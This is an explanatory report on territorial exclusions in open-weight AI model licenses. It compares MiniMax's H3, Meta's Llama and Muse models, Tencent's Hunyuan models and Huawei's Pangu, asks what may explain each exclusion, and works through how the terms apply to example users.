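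The most relevant British court decision, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, was fairly good for developers. In November 2025, the High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" of the pictures used to train it, because the model didn't store those pictures. If that ruling stands, bringing H3's weights into the UK would not in itself infringe the copyright of the studios whose films MiniMax may have trained on. But the court allowed Getty to appeal on this point, so a cautious company could reasonably have waited for the outcome.

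MiniMax may have excluded the US, EU, UK and South Korea because it judged the legal risk to be highest there. All four are large, wealthy markets with active regulators or rights holders. This explanation is more convincing than unusually unclear rules, because uncertainty alone doesn't explain why MiniMax chose these places. It didn't exclude India, which introduced labeling duties for synthetic video in February 2026. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but MiniMax has to deal with Chinese law anyway.

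### Comparing H3 with MiniMax's other models

MiniMax never released the weights for Hailuo 01 and 02, so its language models are a more useful comparison. MiniMax's license for M2.7 permits non-commercial use by "any person obtaining a copy", according to ScanCode LicenseDB. M3 is an even better comparison because it takes images and video as input but produces only text. NVIDIA's developer page *minimaxai / minimax-m3* lists the model's license as non-commercial and its deployment geography as "Global". MiniMax also published the training summary that EU law requires for M3, so it was prepared to deal with European rules for that model.

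MiniMax released M3 in the first half of 2026, while the studios' lawsuit was under way, so the lawsuit did not make it withhold all its models from Americans. Comparing M3 with H3 also suggests that MiniMax worries more about outputs than about training. M3 can interpret video, so it presumably learned from video, possibly including films, but it can't generate clips of characters such as Darth Vader.

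The studios' complaint covers Hailuo's images as well as its videos, so the lawsuit explains the US exclusion for both H3 and H3-Image.

Regulation explains the license for Music 3.0 less well. That license apparently has no territorial clause, although South Korea's labeling duties cover realistic sound as well as video. If unsettled rules on AI-generated content were enough to justify an exclusion, MiniMax would presumably have placed at least some restriction on music too, though it might answer that an AI song is less likely to deceive anyone than a fake video of a politician.

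The other releases support MiniMax's explanation for excluding the US better than its explanation for excluding the EU, UK and South Korea. MiniMax may have worried about facing lawsuits like the American one in those three territories, since Disney and the other studios own rights in Europe and South Korea too. It mentions copyright among its regulatory concerns but doesn't report any studio lawsuit there.

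### Other explanations

Chinese news outlets mostly accepted the legal explanation for excluding the US. The trade site CBINEWS concluded that MiniMax was protecting itself from existing legal risks and had no geopolitical motive. A geopolitical motive also would not easily explain why MiniMax kept the API open and did not exclude American allies such as Japan and Australia.

박, citing the South China Morning Post, links the decision to a wider trend in which Chinese AI companies still publish weights but are becoming more careful about licensing in major markets as lawsuits over training data and outputs increase. That would explain why MiniMax excluded places where nobody had sued it over H3.

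A more skeptical reading is that the exclusion helps MiniMax sell licenses and API access, because commercial users in the four territories have to pay for the API or get a separate license. The company increasingly depends on such customers. Its platform for developers and businesses brought in 63.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 30.3% a year earlier, and 60.8% of all revenue came from outside mainland China.

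The incentive is real, but extra sales are probably a welcome side effect of the exclusion rather than the reason for it. MiniMax has a simpler way to make businesses pay, which is to require authorization for all commercial use everywhere, as it did with M2.7. The same terms for H3 would have let it collect from companies in Tokyo and Toronto as well. Instead, the H3 license lets a Japanese company with $15 million in revenue use the model for free but excludes a Korean student who wouldn't have paid anyway.

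Critics on Hugging Face focused on how MiniMax had publicized the release. One developer asked why it had built up so much excitement about open weights without clearly announcing the restrictions beforehand. The launch post did make the release subject to applicable law, and the company later explained the exclusions publicly. But the lawsuit was more than ten months old at the launch on 31 July, and the judge had refused to dismiss it ten weeks earlier, so MiniMax could have told Americans then that they would probably need a separate license.

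MiniMax was no more specific with its shareholders. In its results on 26 August, more than three weeks after publishing the license, it reported that it had released H3 "with open weights" and was widening the options for businesses and developers. It did not mention the excluded territories in that description.

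## How did Meta keep multimodal Llama models from the EU?

Meta refused to license its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to people and companies based in the EU. It announced the exclusion in July 2024, wrote it into the terms of Llama 3.2 that September and blocked downloads from the EU on its Hugging Face pages. Companies from outside the EU could still sell products built on the models to Europeans. The exclusion still applies to Llama, but in August 2026 Meta released a newer multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, under an open-source license with no regional limit.

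### The dispute over Facebook and Instagram posts

In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama in the coming months, "but not in the EU due to the unpredictable nature" of regulation there. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Meta would also withhold later multimodal models from the EU but would still release a larger text-only Llama 3 there.

Meta didn't name a law in its statement, and ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that the company had not said exactly what worried it. Axios reported that the problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and not the AI Act, which had yet to take effect. The dispute had started two months earlier:

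- In May, Meta announced that it would train AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and their captions. It said it had sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications that offered a way to opt out.
- In June, Meta paused the plan. Axios reports that it was under orders to do so, while ITPro attributes the pause to pressure from privacy groups. The dispute involved data protection authorities in 11 member states, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*.
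- About two weeks later, regulators from across the region sent Meta dozens of questions.

Meta complained that it had heard little back from the regulators after briefing them months before the announcement, and that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. It also argued that a model needs this data to reflect the region's terminology and culture.

This explains Meta's frustration better than it explains the exclusion. The regulators objected to Meta training on people's posts, and withholding the resulting model from the EU would not undo any GDPR violation committed in training it. Text-only Llama models also stayed available in the EU, although the posts contained text as well as pictures. Meta may have considered photos riskier because they often show people who never posted anything, but it didn't say so.

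Meta's explanation also doesn't easily account for the UK. British data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR, and Meta had paused training on British users' posts as well, yet it planned to release the multimodal models there. A Meta representative told Axios that EU regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law. Meta therefore objected more to the regulators' conduct than to the law, and it may have excluded the EU partly to pressure them. But Meta had also recently withdrawn generative models from Brazil after the privacy authority there struck down part of its privacy policy, so withholding models may simply have been how it responded to such risks.

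### The clause in the acceptable use policies

Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024 (Meta, *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement*, 2024). Meta splits the terms for each Llama release between a license agreement, which contains the grant, and an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses such as fraud and weapons development.

Meta put the EU exclusion in its acceptable use policy, below the prohibited uses. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) excludes individuals "domiciled in" the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but not end users of a product or service that incorporates the models. The clause has the same wording in the Llama 3.2 and 3.3 policies, apart from the version number. A developer who read only the license agreement would see a worldwide grant and could easily miss the exclusion.

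Since the clause is about who the user is, the location of the computer doesn't matter:

- A Brazilian company may run Llama 4 on a rented server in Frankfurt.
- A Spanish company may not run it on a server in Virginia.
- A Canadian tourist may run it on a laptop in Rome, but an Italian may not run it on holiday in Toronto.

Meta doesn't define "domiciled" in the policy. The word usually refers to a person's permanent home, but the details differ between legal systems, so it may be unclear whether a Polish student who spends two years in Boston is still domiciled in Poland. It is clearer that the clause covers only EU countries, so developers in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may use the models, even though those countries also apply the GDPR.

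### Meta's answers about companies and employees

Meta answers four questions about the clause in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*:

- Can someone who lives in the EU use the models while working directly for a non-EU company? Yes, for that work, because the license extends to the company. The employee can't use the models for personal projects, but may use other people's products that incorporate them.
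- Can a non-EU company sell products built on the models in the EU? Yes, and its customers there may use them.
- Can a non-EU company use the models if it is affiliated with an EU company? Yes, even if it is a subsidiary of the EU company. But affiliates based in the EU may not take part in developing or distributing anything with the models.
- Can a non-EU company have developers in its EU office work with the models? Yes.

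The answer about sales contradicts some early reporting. Axios had warned in July 2024 that the decision could stop outside companies from offering products based on the models in Europe, and *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* stated this as fact. The clause Meta adopted restricts European developers far more than European consumers. A startup in Boston can build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris, but a competitor in Paris can't build the same app, even for French customers.

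The weights can also legally reach computers in the EU, because Meta lets non-EU companies distribute products that "contain" the models. A customer in Lyon could have a photo editor on her laptop that includes Llama 4, and she may run the model as part of that product. If she took the weights out and built something else with them, she would presumably stop being an end user and would need a license that Meta doesn't give her.

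The answers about affiliates and offices are harder to apply together. An office is part of the company, but a subsidiary is a separate company with its own principal place of business. An American company's engineers in Dublin may therefore develop products with Llama 4 if the company employs them directly, but not if its Irish subsidiary does. Multinationals often hire through local subsidiaries, so this could rule out many engineers at American multinationals.

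A European company, such as a German carmaker, can't use Llama 4, but its American subsidiary can. The subsidiary could develop a voice assistant in Michigan and sell it to drivers in Germany, but the parent company would have to stay out of both development and distribution, which would be inconvenient.

Meta's four answers don't cover cloud access. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and other companies host Llama models, and a Spanish firm that sends requests to one of them never handles the weights. The firm might count as an end user of the cloud service. But if it sells its own app built on that service, it looks more like a developer, and the exception for end users may not apply to it.

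If the terms prohibit someone's use, they can email Meta a detailed request, which Meta considers case by case. Meta mentions researchers, academic institutions and government agencies as possible applicants. It doesn't give criteria for approval, whereas MiniMax says it reviews safeguards and deployment plans.

### Why the clause covered all of Llama 4

The clause applies only to the multimodal models in each release, so its effect changed with what Meta released.

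EU developers were not allowed to use Llama 3.2's vision models, but the text-only versions with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were "available as usual", as the developer Durner wrote in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

Llama 3.3 was a single text-only model with 70 billion parameters, but Meta kept the EU exclusion in its policy, probably because it copied the clause from the previous one. In the Hugging Face thread *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the user ptrdvn asked whether the exclusion covered a model that couldn't take images. A reply from Meta's account confirmed that it didn't.

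Llama 4, released in April 2025, no longer included a text-only model. Both of its models, Scout and Maverick, process images as well as text, so EU companies and residents had no license for either, as IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) reported. This included developers who only wanted to work with text, because the clause applies to multimodal models regardless of how developers use them. Llama 3.3 remained the newest Llama that an EU company could freely build on.

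Meta wrote its EU exclusion for multimodal models when only some Llama models were multimodal. As image input became standard, the exclusion covered more of the Llama family without Meta having to change its policy toward the EU.

The AI Act is at best part of the reason Meta excluded the EU. Axios traced the original decision to the GDPR, and Meta had used the same wording in September 2024 as it did in 2025. IO+, a Dutch technology site, thought the AI Act's transparency and compliance rules were the likely motive. Those rules may have added to Meta's concerns by 2025, when the Act had become law.

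### The download block on Hugging Face

Meta also blocked EU visitors to its official Hugging Face pages from downloading the multimodal models. According to a notice that Durner copied when Llama 3.2 came out, Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". The notice referred visitors to the acceptable use policy and the FAQ.

The block and the clause exclude different people, because the block depends on where someone is when they try to download the files. An engineer in an American company's Dublin office has permission to use the model but can't download it from that office. An Italian on holiday in Toronto can download the model but doesn't have permission to use it.

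An Italian engineer can ask a colleague in the United States to send the files, and Meta is unlikely to find out. The download block still has a practical advantage over a clause near the end of a long policy, because most excluded developers learn about the exclusion before they have built anything.

Developers who wrote about the exclusion mostly wanted to know what they could still use. Neither Durner nor ptrdvn argued with the policy. Durner's short post quoted the clause and pointed readers to the models that were still available, and ptrdvn thanked Meta for the clarification.

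Journalists were more critical, though they disagreed about who was at fault. IO+ described Llama 4 as open source "but not for the EU", which is a contradiction under the Open Source Definition. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* blamed the regulators instead, arguing that EU rules had prompted a decision that probably set back European AI and did little for citizens. That criticism is fair only if Meta had no reasonable alternative, but its plans for the UK suggest it was willing to release the models under very similar law.

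### The Muse models

Meta has kept the clause even after the end of the dispute that led to it. The company began training on EU users' public posts in May 2025, less than two months after it released Llama 4. In late August 2026 its developer site still carried the four answers about the EU, and there is no sign that Meta has changed Llama's terms since.

Meta has since moved on to a new family of models called Muse. It did not publish the weights of the first, Muse Spark, a decision that *Life After Llama* describes as a break with the company's open-weights strategy. Muse Spark is multimodal, but Meta placed it on the EU market on 8 April 2026, according to the model's public training summary (Meta, 2026), which also lists information from Meta's own products and services among the training data. Evidently, Meta no longer thought that European privacy rules prevented it from offering a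 multimodal model in the EU, at least on its own servers.

Four months later, Meta also gave Europeans the weights of a multimodal model. Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August, has 30 billion parameters and accepts images and video, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta licensed it under Apache 2.0, so developers in the EU have the same rights as those in the US and don't have to work out where their company has its principal place of business. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the license a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

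Meta doesn't seem to have explained why it dropped the regional limit, but competition with China is a likely reason. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay on the day of the release that presented open-source AI as critical to challenging Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. If Meta had excluded EU developers again, many of them would probably have used those Chinese models.

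Better relations with EU regulators are a less likely reason. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that Europe was on the wrong path (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

The terms of Meta's largest open-weight release of 2026 are less clear. Muse Spark Open, published on 15 October, is a multimodal model with 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the open version of Muse Spark 1.2. This time Meta wrote its own Muse Model License instead of using Apache 2.0. The license has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

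Meta mentions no regional exclusion in that announcement, but it covers the license in one sentence. MiniMax's launch post for H3 didn't list any excluded territories either, so the omission doesn't prove that Europeans have a license.

The model's hosts are better evidence. Nebius, one of Meta's launch partners, is a Dutch cloud company and would have had no rights under a clause like Llama 4's. Meta could have given Nebius separate permission, especially as Meta has committed to spend up to $27 billion with the company. But launching a model through a Dutch host would be odd if other Dutch companies couldn't license it, and Constantin, who wrote about what the release meant for Europe, mentions no such restriction.

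## Which other open-weight licenses excluded regions before H3?

Tencent, the Chinese company that runs WeChat, excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the license for a video model in December 2024, 20 months before MiniMax published H3's weights. Parts of the H3 license repeat Tencent's wording exactly. In mid-2025, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, barred people from using one of its language models in the EU. Neither company excluded the United States.

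### Tencent's Hunyuan releases

Tencent (2024) released the first Hunyuan 3D, a model in its Hunyuan family that makes three-dimensional objects, for non-commercial use only. Tencent may already have been limiting its licenses by territory then, because a later Hunyuan license includes an acceptable use policy dated 5 November 2024 whose first prohibition is using the model "Outside the Territory". But the date is weak evidence, because the policy also mentions a model from January 2025. Tencent evidently edited the text without changing the date.

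From December 2024 the exclusion is explicit. Tencent put a notice in capital letters at the top of at least four licenses, declaring that the agreement does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea:

- HunyuanVideo, a video model that Tencent (2024) released on 3 December 2024
- Hunyuan3D 2.0, which Tencent (2025) released on 21 January 2025
- Hunyuan3D 2.1, which Tencent (2025) released on 13 June 2025
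- HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator that Tencent (2025) released on 28 September 2025

HunyuanVideo-1.5 followed in November 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* entry lists its license as the Tencent Hunyuan Community License Agreement. The first HunyuanVideo's license has the same name, so the new model probably has the same limits.

Tencent has also revised the Hunyuan3D 2.0 license. The original licensor was a subsidiary called THL A29 Limited, which no longer exists. Tencent changed the definition of the licensor, told users to read older copies as if they had the new definition, and asked them to pass on only the latest version. It kept the territorial clause.

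### How Tencent limits the territory

Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0 license defines the Territory as the whole world except the EU, the UK and South Korea. Section 2 grants rights "for the Territory only", and Section 3 lets licensees pass the model on "exclusively in the Territory". Section 5(c) forbids them to use the model or display its output anywhere else, and describes any such use as "unlicensed and unauthorized".

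Tencent states in the notice at the top that the agreement does not apply in the EU, so it is a little odd that it uses section 5(c) to forbid things there. The most natural reading is that a designer from Tokyo who has accepted the license is still bound by section 5(c) while visiting Berlin, whereas a designer based in Berlin has no agreement with Tencent.

Tencent also tries to bind people who use Hunyuan3D 2.0 only through a hosted service. Under the license's opening paragraph, they accept the agreement by using the model. Someone who makes a 3D chair on another company's website would therefore have accepted Tencent's terms, perhaps without knowing that the website runs a Tencent model. Atlas Cloud, by contrast, tells customers that the H3 license binds only people who have downloaded the files.

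People who receive the model inside a finished consumer product are exempt from the distribution rules in section 3 but not from section 5(c), so they still may not use the product in France. Meta, by contrast, lets Europeans use finished products built on its multimodal Llama models.

Arunderan, a user in the EU, asked in *Hunyuan License?*, a ComfyUI forum post, whether it was legal to make HunyuanVideo clips there, put them on YouTube and use them commercially. Arunderan also mentioned a rumor that a well-known AI video maker had taken down a Hunyuan clip because of the license. If the HunyuanVideo license has the same ban on outputs as Hunyuan3D 2.0's, the answer to all three questions is no.

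### Similarities between Tencent's license and H3's

The H3 license closely resembles the Hunyuan3D 2.0 license, including in the territorial clause:

| Subject | Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0 license | MiniMax's H3 license |
|---|---|---|
| What licensees may not do outside the territory | "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" (5(c)) | "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" (V.4) |
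| First prohibited use in Exhibit A | Use outside the Territory | Use outside the Applicable Territory |
| Ownership of outputs | Tencent "claims no rights in Outputs You generate" (6(d)) | MiniMax "claims no rights over the Outputs you generate" (VI.4) |
| Optional credit | "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan" (3(c)) | "Powered by MiniMax H3" (III.3) |
| Using outputs to improve other AI models | Forbidden (5(b)) | Forbidden (V.3) |
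| Law and courts | Hong Kong (9) | Hong Kong (IX) |

The sections are also in the same order. In both licenses, section 3 covers distribution, section 4 sets a threshold for large companies, section 5 contains the rules of use and section 6 deals with intellectual property. In both versions of section 6, the first clause is about who owns derivatives, the third is about the licensee's duty to cover the licensor's legal losses, and the fourth is about outputs.

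This much overlap suggests a shared template. It doesn't prove that MiniMax copied from Tencent, because both companies could have worked from a third document or used the same lawyers. Developers often borrow license terms. Tencent's threshold for large companies, for example, closely follows the wording of Meta's Llama licenses, with 1 million monthly users in place of Meta's 700 million. But Meta can't be the source of the territorial wording, since its regional clause depends on where a person lives or a company is based.

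MiniMax did make changes. Apart from adding the United States, these are the main ones:

- MiniMax bases its threshold on revenue, while Tencent counts monthly users.
- MiniMax requires commercial products to display the model's name. Tencent wants more distance: a company that offers a service built on Hunyuan must give its own full legal name and make clear that Tencent has no connection with the service.
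- MiniMax requires commercial services to build and review safeguards against abuse. Tencent lists prohibited uses but has no equivalent duty.
- MiniMax invites people in the excluded territories to apply for a license and calls the limits temporary. Tencent accepts applications from companies above its user threshold, but its license offers nothing similar to people in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

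A shared template might also help explain MiniMax's choice of territories, since its regulatory argument doesn't fit the UK or South Korea especially well. If MiniMax's lawyers started from a text that already excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, they only had to decide whether to keep the list. MiniMax added only the United States, and gave its most specific reason for that exclusion, the Hollywood lawsuit.

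MiniMax repeated the exclusions for H3-Image but apparently left them out of its license for Music 3.0. So even if the list came from somewhere else, MiniMax must have chosen which models to apply it to.

### Why Tencent chose the EU, the UK and South Korea

Tencent gives no reason for the exclusion in the Hunyuan3D 2.0 license, and it doesn't seem to have published one elsewhere.

Tencent excluded South Korea from the HunyuanVideo license more than three weeks before the country's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The exclusion therefore wasn't a response to an existing law, though Tencent may have been anticipating this one. The UK had no general AI law either.

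Rules on deepfakes are a plausible reason for restricting HunyuanVideo, but a weaker one for restricting Hunyuan3D, which generates objects such as furniture and game characters. Copyright concerns could explain both restrictions, since a 3D model of a famous cartoon character can infringe just as a video can. But if copyright had been Tencent's main worry, it would also have had good reason to exclude the United States, where statutory damages are large.

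The EU AI Act may explain the ban on outputs. It can apply to a company outside the EU if people use the output of its AI system inside the EU, and a license that covered only the weights would not prohibit that use. The Act does not explain why Tencent applied the same ban to the other two countries.

### Huawei's ban on use in the EU

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter language model, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Huawei trained it on its own Ascend chips, which interested developers because American sanctions limit China's access to Nvidia's best hardware.

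Within days, a user quoted the territorial clause in *Huawei releases an open weight model trained on Huawei Ascend GPUs*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. Clause 3, headed "Conditions for License Grant", requires users to "represent and warrant" that they will not directly or indirectly access, download, install, run or modify the model "within the European Union".

Huawei's clause is a promise by the user, whereas Tencent limits the grant and adds a promise. Its heading suggests that Huawei's promise is also a condition of the permission, so breaking it would probably end the license. Like Tencent's clause, Huawei's depends on where people use the model. An engineer in Paris who used a server in Zurich might be indirectly using the model within the EU.

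The clause also goes further than Tencent's by explicitly banning downloads. The part quoted on Hacker News doesn't mention outputs, so a company in Singapore could apparently use Pangu Pro MoE to write a report and send it to a customer in Madrid. The quoted part also doesn't mention the UK or South Korea.

Huawei doesn't appear to have explained the ban, so the motives suggested on Hacker News are guesses. Most commenters suspected the AI Act. One argued that Huawei had probably skipped an evaluation that the Act requires for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The numbers don't support this. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings the evaluation duty with it, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Huawei's model card, which a user reposted on Hugging Face as ascend-tribe's *盘古 Pro MoE*, gives 16 billion active parameters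 and 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴

That is about a seventh of the threshold. The Act's basic duties for general-purpose AI models are a better candidate. They apply to smaller models too and took effect on 2 August 2025, about a month after the release.

Other commenters doubted that Huawei ever meant to enforce the clause. They thought the company wanted a written record of telling Europeans not to use the model, in case somebody later tried to hold it responsible. One asked whether a license could openly say so, by banning use in the EU while promising never to act against anyone who ignored the ban. That would be more honest, but it would also make the ban weaker evidence that Huawei wanted to keep the model out of Europe.

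Another commenter saw no reason to follow a Chinese company's license because they thought Chinese companies don't care about licenses themselves. But when an anonymous group accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, Huawei's research lab replied on 5 July that it had strictly followed the license terms of the open-source code it used.

### Later openPangu models

Huawei now releases its models under the name openPangu. The model card for one of them, *openPangu-R-72B-2512*, identifies the license as version 1.0 of the openPangu Model License Agreement and describes it as "intended to be used permissively". The card doesn't mention the EU.

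This offers European developers little reassurance, because Huawei's card for Pangu Pro MoE described the older license in almost the same terms, as intended to permit use and advance AI, and also left out the EU ban. Both times, Huawei referred readers to a separate license file for the details. Someone who reads only the model card could miss the ban, much as a reader of Meta's Llama license could miss the EU exclusion in the acceptable use policy.

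Huawei released the 92-billion-parameter openPangu 2.0 Flash on 30 June 2026 and openPangu 2.0 Pro on 31 July, the day MiniMax launched H3. 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports that 2.0 Pro has 505 billion parameters, about 18 billion of them active for each token, and that Huawei trained it on about 34 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, still well below the AI Act's threshold. Huawei described the release as open source, but it does not meet the Open Source Definition if its license kept the EU ban from 2025.

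### Whether H3 was the first to exclude the United States

H3 appears to be the first prominent open-weight model with a license that excludes the United States. Meta and Tencent did not exclude the country, and neither did Huawei in the clause quoted on Hacker News. A lesser-known developer may have done so earlier, since anyone can publish a model under their own terms.

Huawei did not exclude the United States, even though it has been under American trade restrictions since 2019. If Chinese developers were excluding countries for political reasons, Huawei would have been an obvious company to do so. This makes MiniMax's own explanation, the Hollywood studios' lawsuit against it, more believable. Tencent and Huawei did not face that lawsuit when they released their models.

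### Country exclusions in older software licenses

Some software had geographical limits long before anyone published model weights. A commenter in the Huawei discussion recalled that American export law used to restrict strong encryption, so users had to choose between a secure and an insecure version of the Netscape browser. The law required that restriction, whereas MiniMax doesn't cite any law that forbids it to release H3's weights in the four territories.

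The GNU General Public License (GPL) version 2, which the Free Software Foundation published in 1991, offers a closer comparison. It is the license of the Linux kernel, and the Open Source Initiative recognizes it as an open-source license. Under section 8, if patents or copyrighted interfaces restrict a program's distribution or use in certain countries, the original copyright holder may exclude those countries from the area where people can distribute it. (An interface here is the set of commands that lets one program work with another.)

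Suppose a programmer writes a video player that uses a compression method patented in the United States but not in India or France. The programmer could exclude the United States from the license and let people in the other countries share the player freely. Without the exclusion, the license would appear to permit distribution that the patent holder could stop.

This is a much narrower power than the one MiniMax uses:

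- The GPL allows an exclusion only where patents or copyrighted interfaces already restrict the program. MiniMax and Tencent exclude places without having to show that anything blocks the model there.
- The GPL exclusion limits distribution. The license doesn't restrict running the program, and the developers of ccBT, a file-sharing program released under it, list using the software "for any purpose" among the freedoms it grants. Under the H3 license, even running the model privately in an excluded territory is forbidden.
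- An author who uses section 8 usually can't make exceptions, because the patent belongs to somebody else. MiniMax can let an American use H3 by approving an application.

MiniMax's reason for excluding the United States comes closest to the purpose of section 8, because the studios' copyrights also belong to third parties. But the studios' claims are still unproven and concern Hailuo, not H3. If their copyrights blocked the use of H3 in the United States, a license from MiniMax wouldn't remove that obstacle.

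The Free Software Foundation left section 8 out of version 3 of the GPL, which it published in 2007.

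## How do the exclusions differ when applied to the same users?

Meta's exclusion depends on who the user is, while MiniMax, Tencent and Huawei base theirs on where somebody uses the model. An American company's developers in Berlin may work with Llama 4 but not with H3 or Hunyuan. A studio in Singapore breaks two of the licenses if it makes an advertisement with the models and shows it in Paris.

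| | MiniMax H3 | Meta Llama 4 | Tencent HunyuanImage 3.0 | Huawei Pangu Pro MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions excluded | EU, UK, South Korea, US | EU | EU, UK, South Korea | EU |
| What triggers the exclusion | Place of use | A person's domicile or a company's principal place of business | Place of use | Place of use |
| Are outputs covered? | Yes | No | Yes | Not in the quoted clause |
| May outsiders sell products into the region? | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
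| Route to permission | Application form, or a paid license from Comfy | Email to Meta, case by case | None for the excluded regions | None known |
| Official download block | None | Login and identity form; possibly a block on EU visitors | None known | None known |
| Governing law | Hong Kong | California | Hong Kong | Not in the quoted clause |

The Huawei column covers only the clause that a user quoted in *Huawei releases an open weight model trained on Huawei Ascend GPUs*. According to openPangu, Huawei's later models, such as openPangu-R-7B-2512, use a newer license, version 1.0 of the openPangu Model License Agreement. It is unclear whether Huawei kept the EU ban in that version.

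### Tests based on the person and tests based on place

One commenter in the Huawei discussion thought the company's EU ban "sounds similar" to Meta's treatment of Llama. Both keep a model from Europeans, but the tests work differently:

- **Person.** Meta's test depends on where someone lives or where a company has its main office. The result stays the same when the user travels or rents a computer abroad.
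- **Place.** Under the other three licenses, the same user can have permission in one country and lose it by crossing a border. MiniMax and Tencent apply this to outputs too, so a file can also cross into a country where the user may not show it.

A company can usually check once whether Meta's exclusion applies, by looking at where it has its headquarters. It has to check MiniMax's exclusion separately for every office, server and audience. But because MiniMax's exclusion depends on location, it doesn't shut anyone out completely, and a European can still use the model while traveling outside the excluded regions.

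The five users below run downloaded weights and have no separate permission. They would use H3 for video clips, HunyuanImage 3.0 for still pictures, and Llama 4 or Pangu Pro MoE for text such as an advertisement's script.

### A freelance editor in Berlin

An editor who lives and works in Berlin has no license to use any of the four models in Germany. Meta's license excludes her because she is domiciled there, and the other three licenses exclude her because she would be using the models there.

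If she spent a week working in Zurich, she could run H3, HunyuanImage 3.0 or Pangu Pro MoE, since Switzerland is not in the EU. She still couldn't use Llama 4. Back in Berlin, she would not be allowed to show clients the H3 clips or Hunyuan pictures she had made on the trip.

Under Llama 4's license, a job with a company outside the EU would help a freelancer living in Germany more than a trip outside the EU. Meta allows someone who lives in the EU to use the model for a company outside it, but only mentions people the company employs directly. It is unclear whether a freelancer working for a London studio qualifies. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) defines the licensee to include an employer "or any other person or entity" on whose behalf somebody accepts the terms. The freelancer could argue that she accepted on the studio's behalf, which would make the studio the licensee.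 Meta could answer that she is running her own business in Germany.

The same agreement names Meta Platforms Ireland as the licensor for anyone in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, even though the policy gives EU residents no rights. Meta doesn't exclude developers in Switzerland or in the area's three non-EU members, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so the clause still applies to them.

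Without the weights, the editor can still use a finished product that contains Llama 4 or make H3 clips through a hosted API. Atlas Cloud paid $0.70 for a five-second clip in 2K, a higher resolution than the downloadable files produce on their own. Tencent's license for HunyuanImage 3.0 is stricter because it defines output to include anything made "via a Hosted Service", so she could not avoid the ban by using another company's website.

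### A Texas company with developers in Berlin

Suppose a software company has its headquarters in Austin and directly employs six developers in Berlin. Under Meta's test it is a non-EU company, so all six may work with Llama 4. The company may also sell the resulting product in the EU, in line with what Meta calls its "standard global distribution business practices".

Under Tencent's license, the company's Austin staff may adapt HunyuanImage 3.0 and sell a product built on it in the United States, but they may not send the model to the Berlin office or sell the product in Germany, because Tencent allows distribution "exclusively in the Territory". The company also promises not to "encourage or permit anyone else" to break the terms, so it would be responsible if a manager told the Berlin team to use the model.

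A violation in Berlin could also end the Austin staff's permission to use the model, because Tencent may terminate the agreement after any breach. The company would then have to delete the model everywhere.

The quoted Huawei clause similarly allows the Austin team, but not the Berlin team, to develop with Pangu Pro MoE. Sales are less certain, because the clause mainly lists things users do with the model themselves, such as installing and running it. If customers in Germany ran the product on their own computers, the company would probably be helping them do what the clause forbids. If they only received text from a server in Texas, the company would have a better argument that the clause permits the sales.

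The company cannot use H3 in either office, because MiniMax excludes the United States as well as the EU. It could open a studio in Toronto and use H3 there, but staff could not show the clips to their headquarters in Austin. Even showing one to a manager on a video call would count as displaying an output in an excluded territory.

If the headquarters is instead in Berlin and the six developers are in Austin, Meta refuses a license to the whole company, including those developers. Tencent and Huawei let the developers in Austin use their models. A multinational with offices inside and outside Europe therefore needs to know where it is based before choosing between Llama and Hunyuan.

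### A Singapore studio with an advertisement in Paris

All four licenses allow the studio to make the advertisement in Singapore. If the studio used H3 for the video or HunyuanImage 3.0 for a poster, the model's license doesn't allow it to show that work in Paris.

A script from Llama 4 causes no territorial problem, because the studio isn't based in the EU and Meta places no regional limit on outputs. Meta's policy prohibits the studio from passing the script off as human work, but that rule applies in Singapore too. A script from Pangu Pro MoE also appears to be allowed.

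The studio might instead deliver the file to a French client and let the client show it. MiniMax requires licensees to bind downstream users to all of section V, which includes the ban on outputs. Tencent's equivalent requirement covers only sections 5(a) and 5(b), while the ban on displaying outputs abroad is in 5(c). Section 5(a) brings in the acceptable use policy, whose first rule prohibits using the model outside the Territory but doesn't mention outputs.

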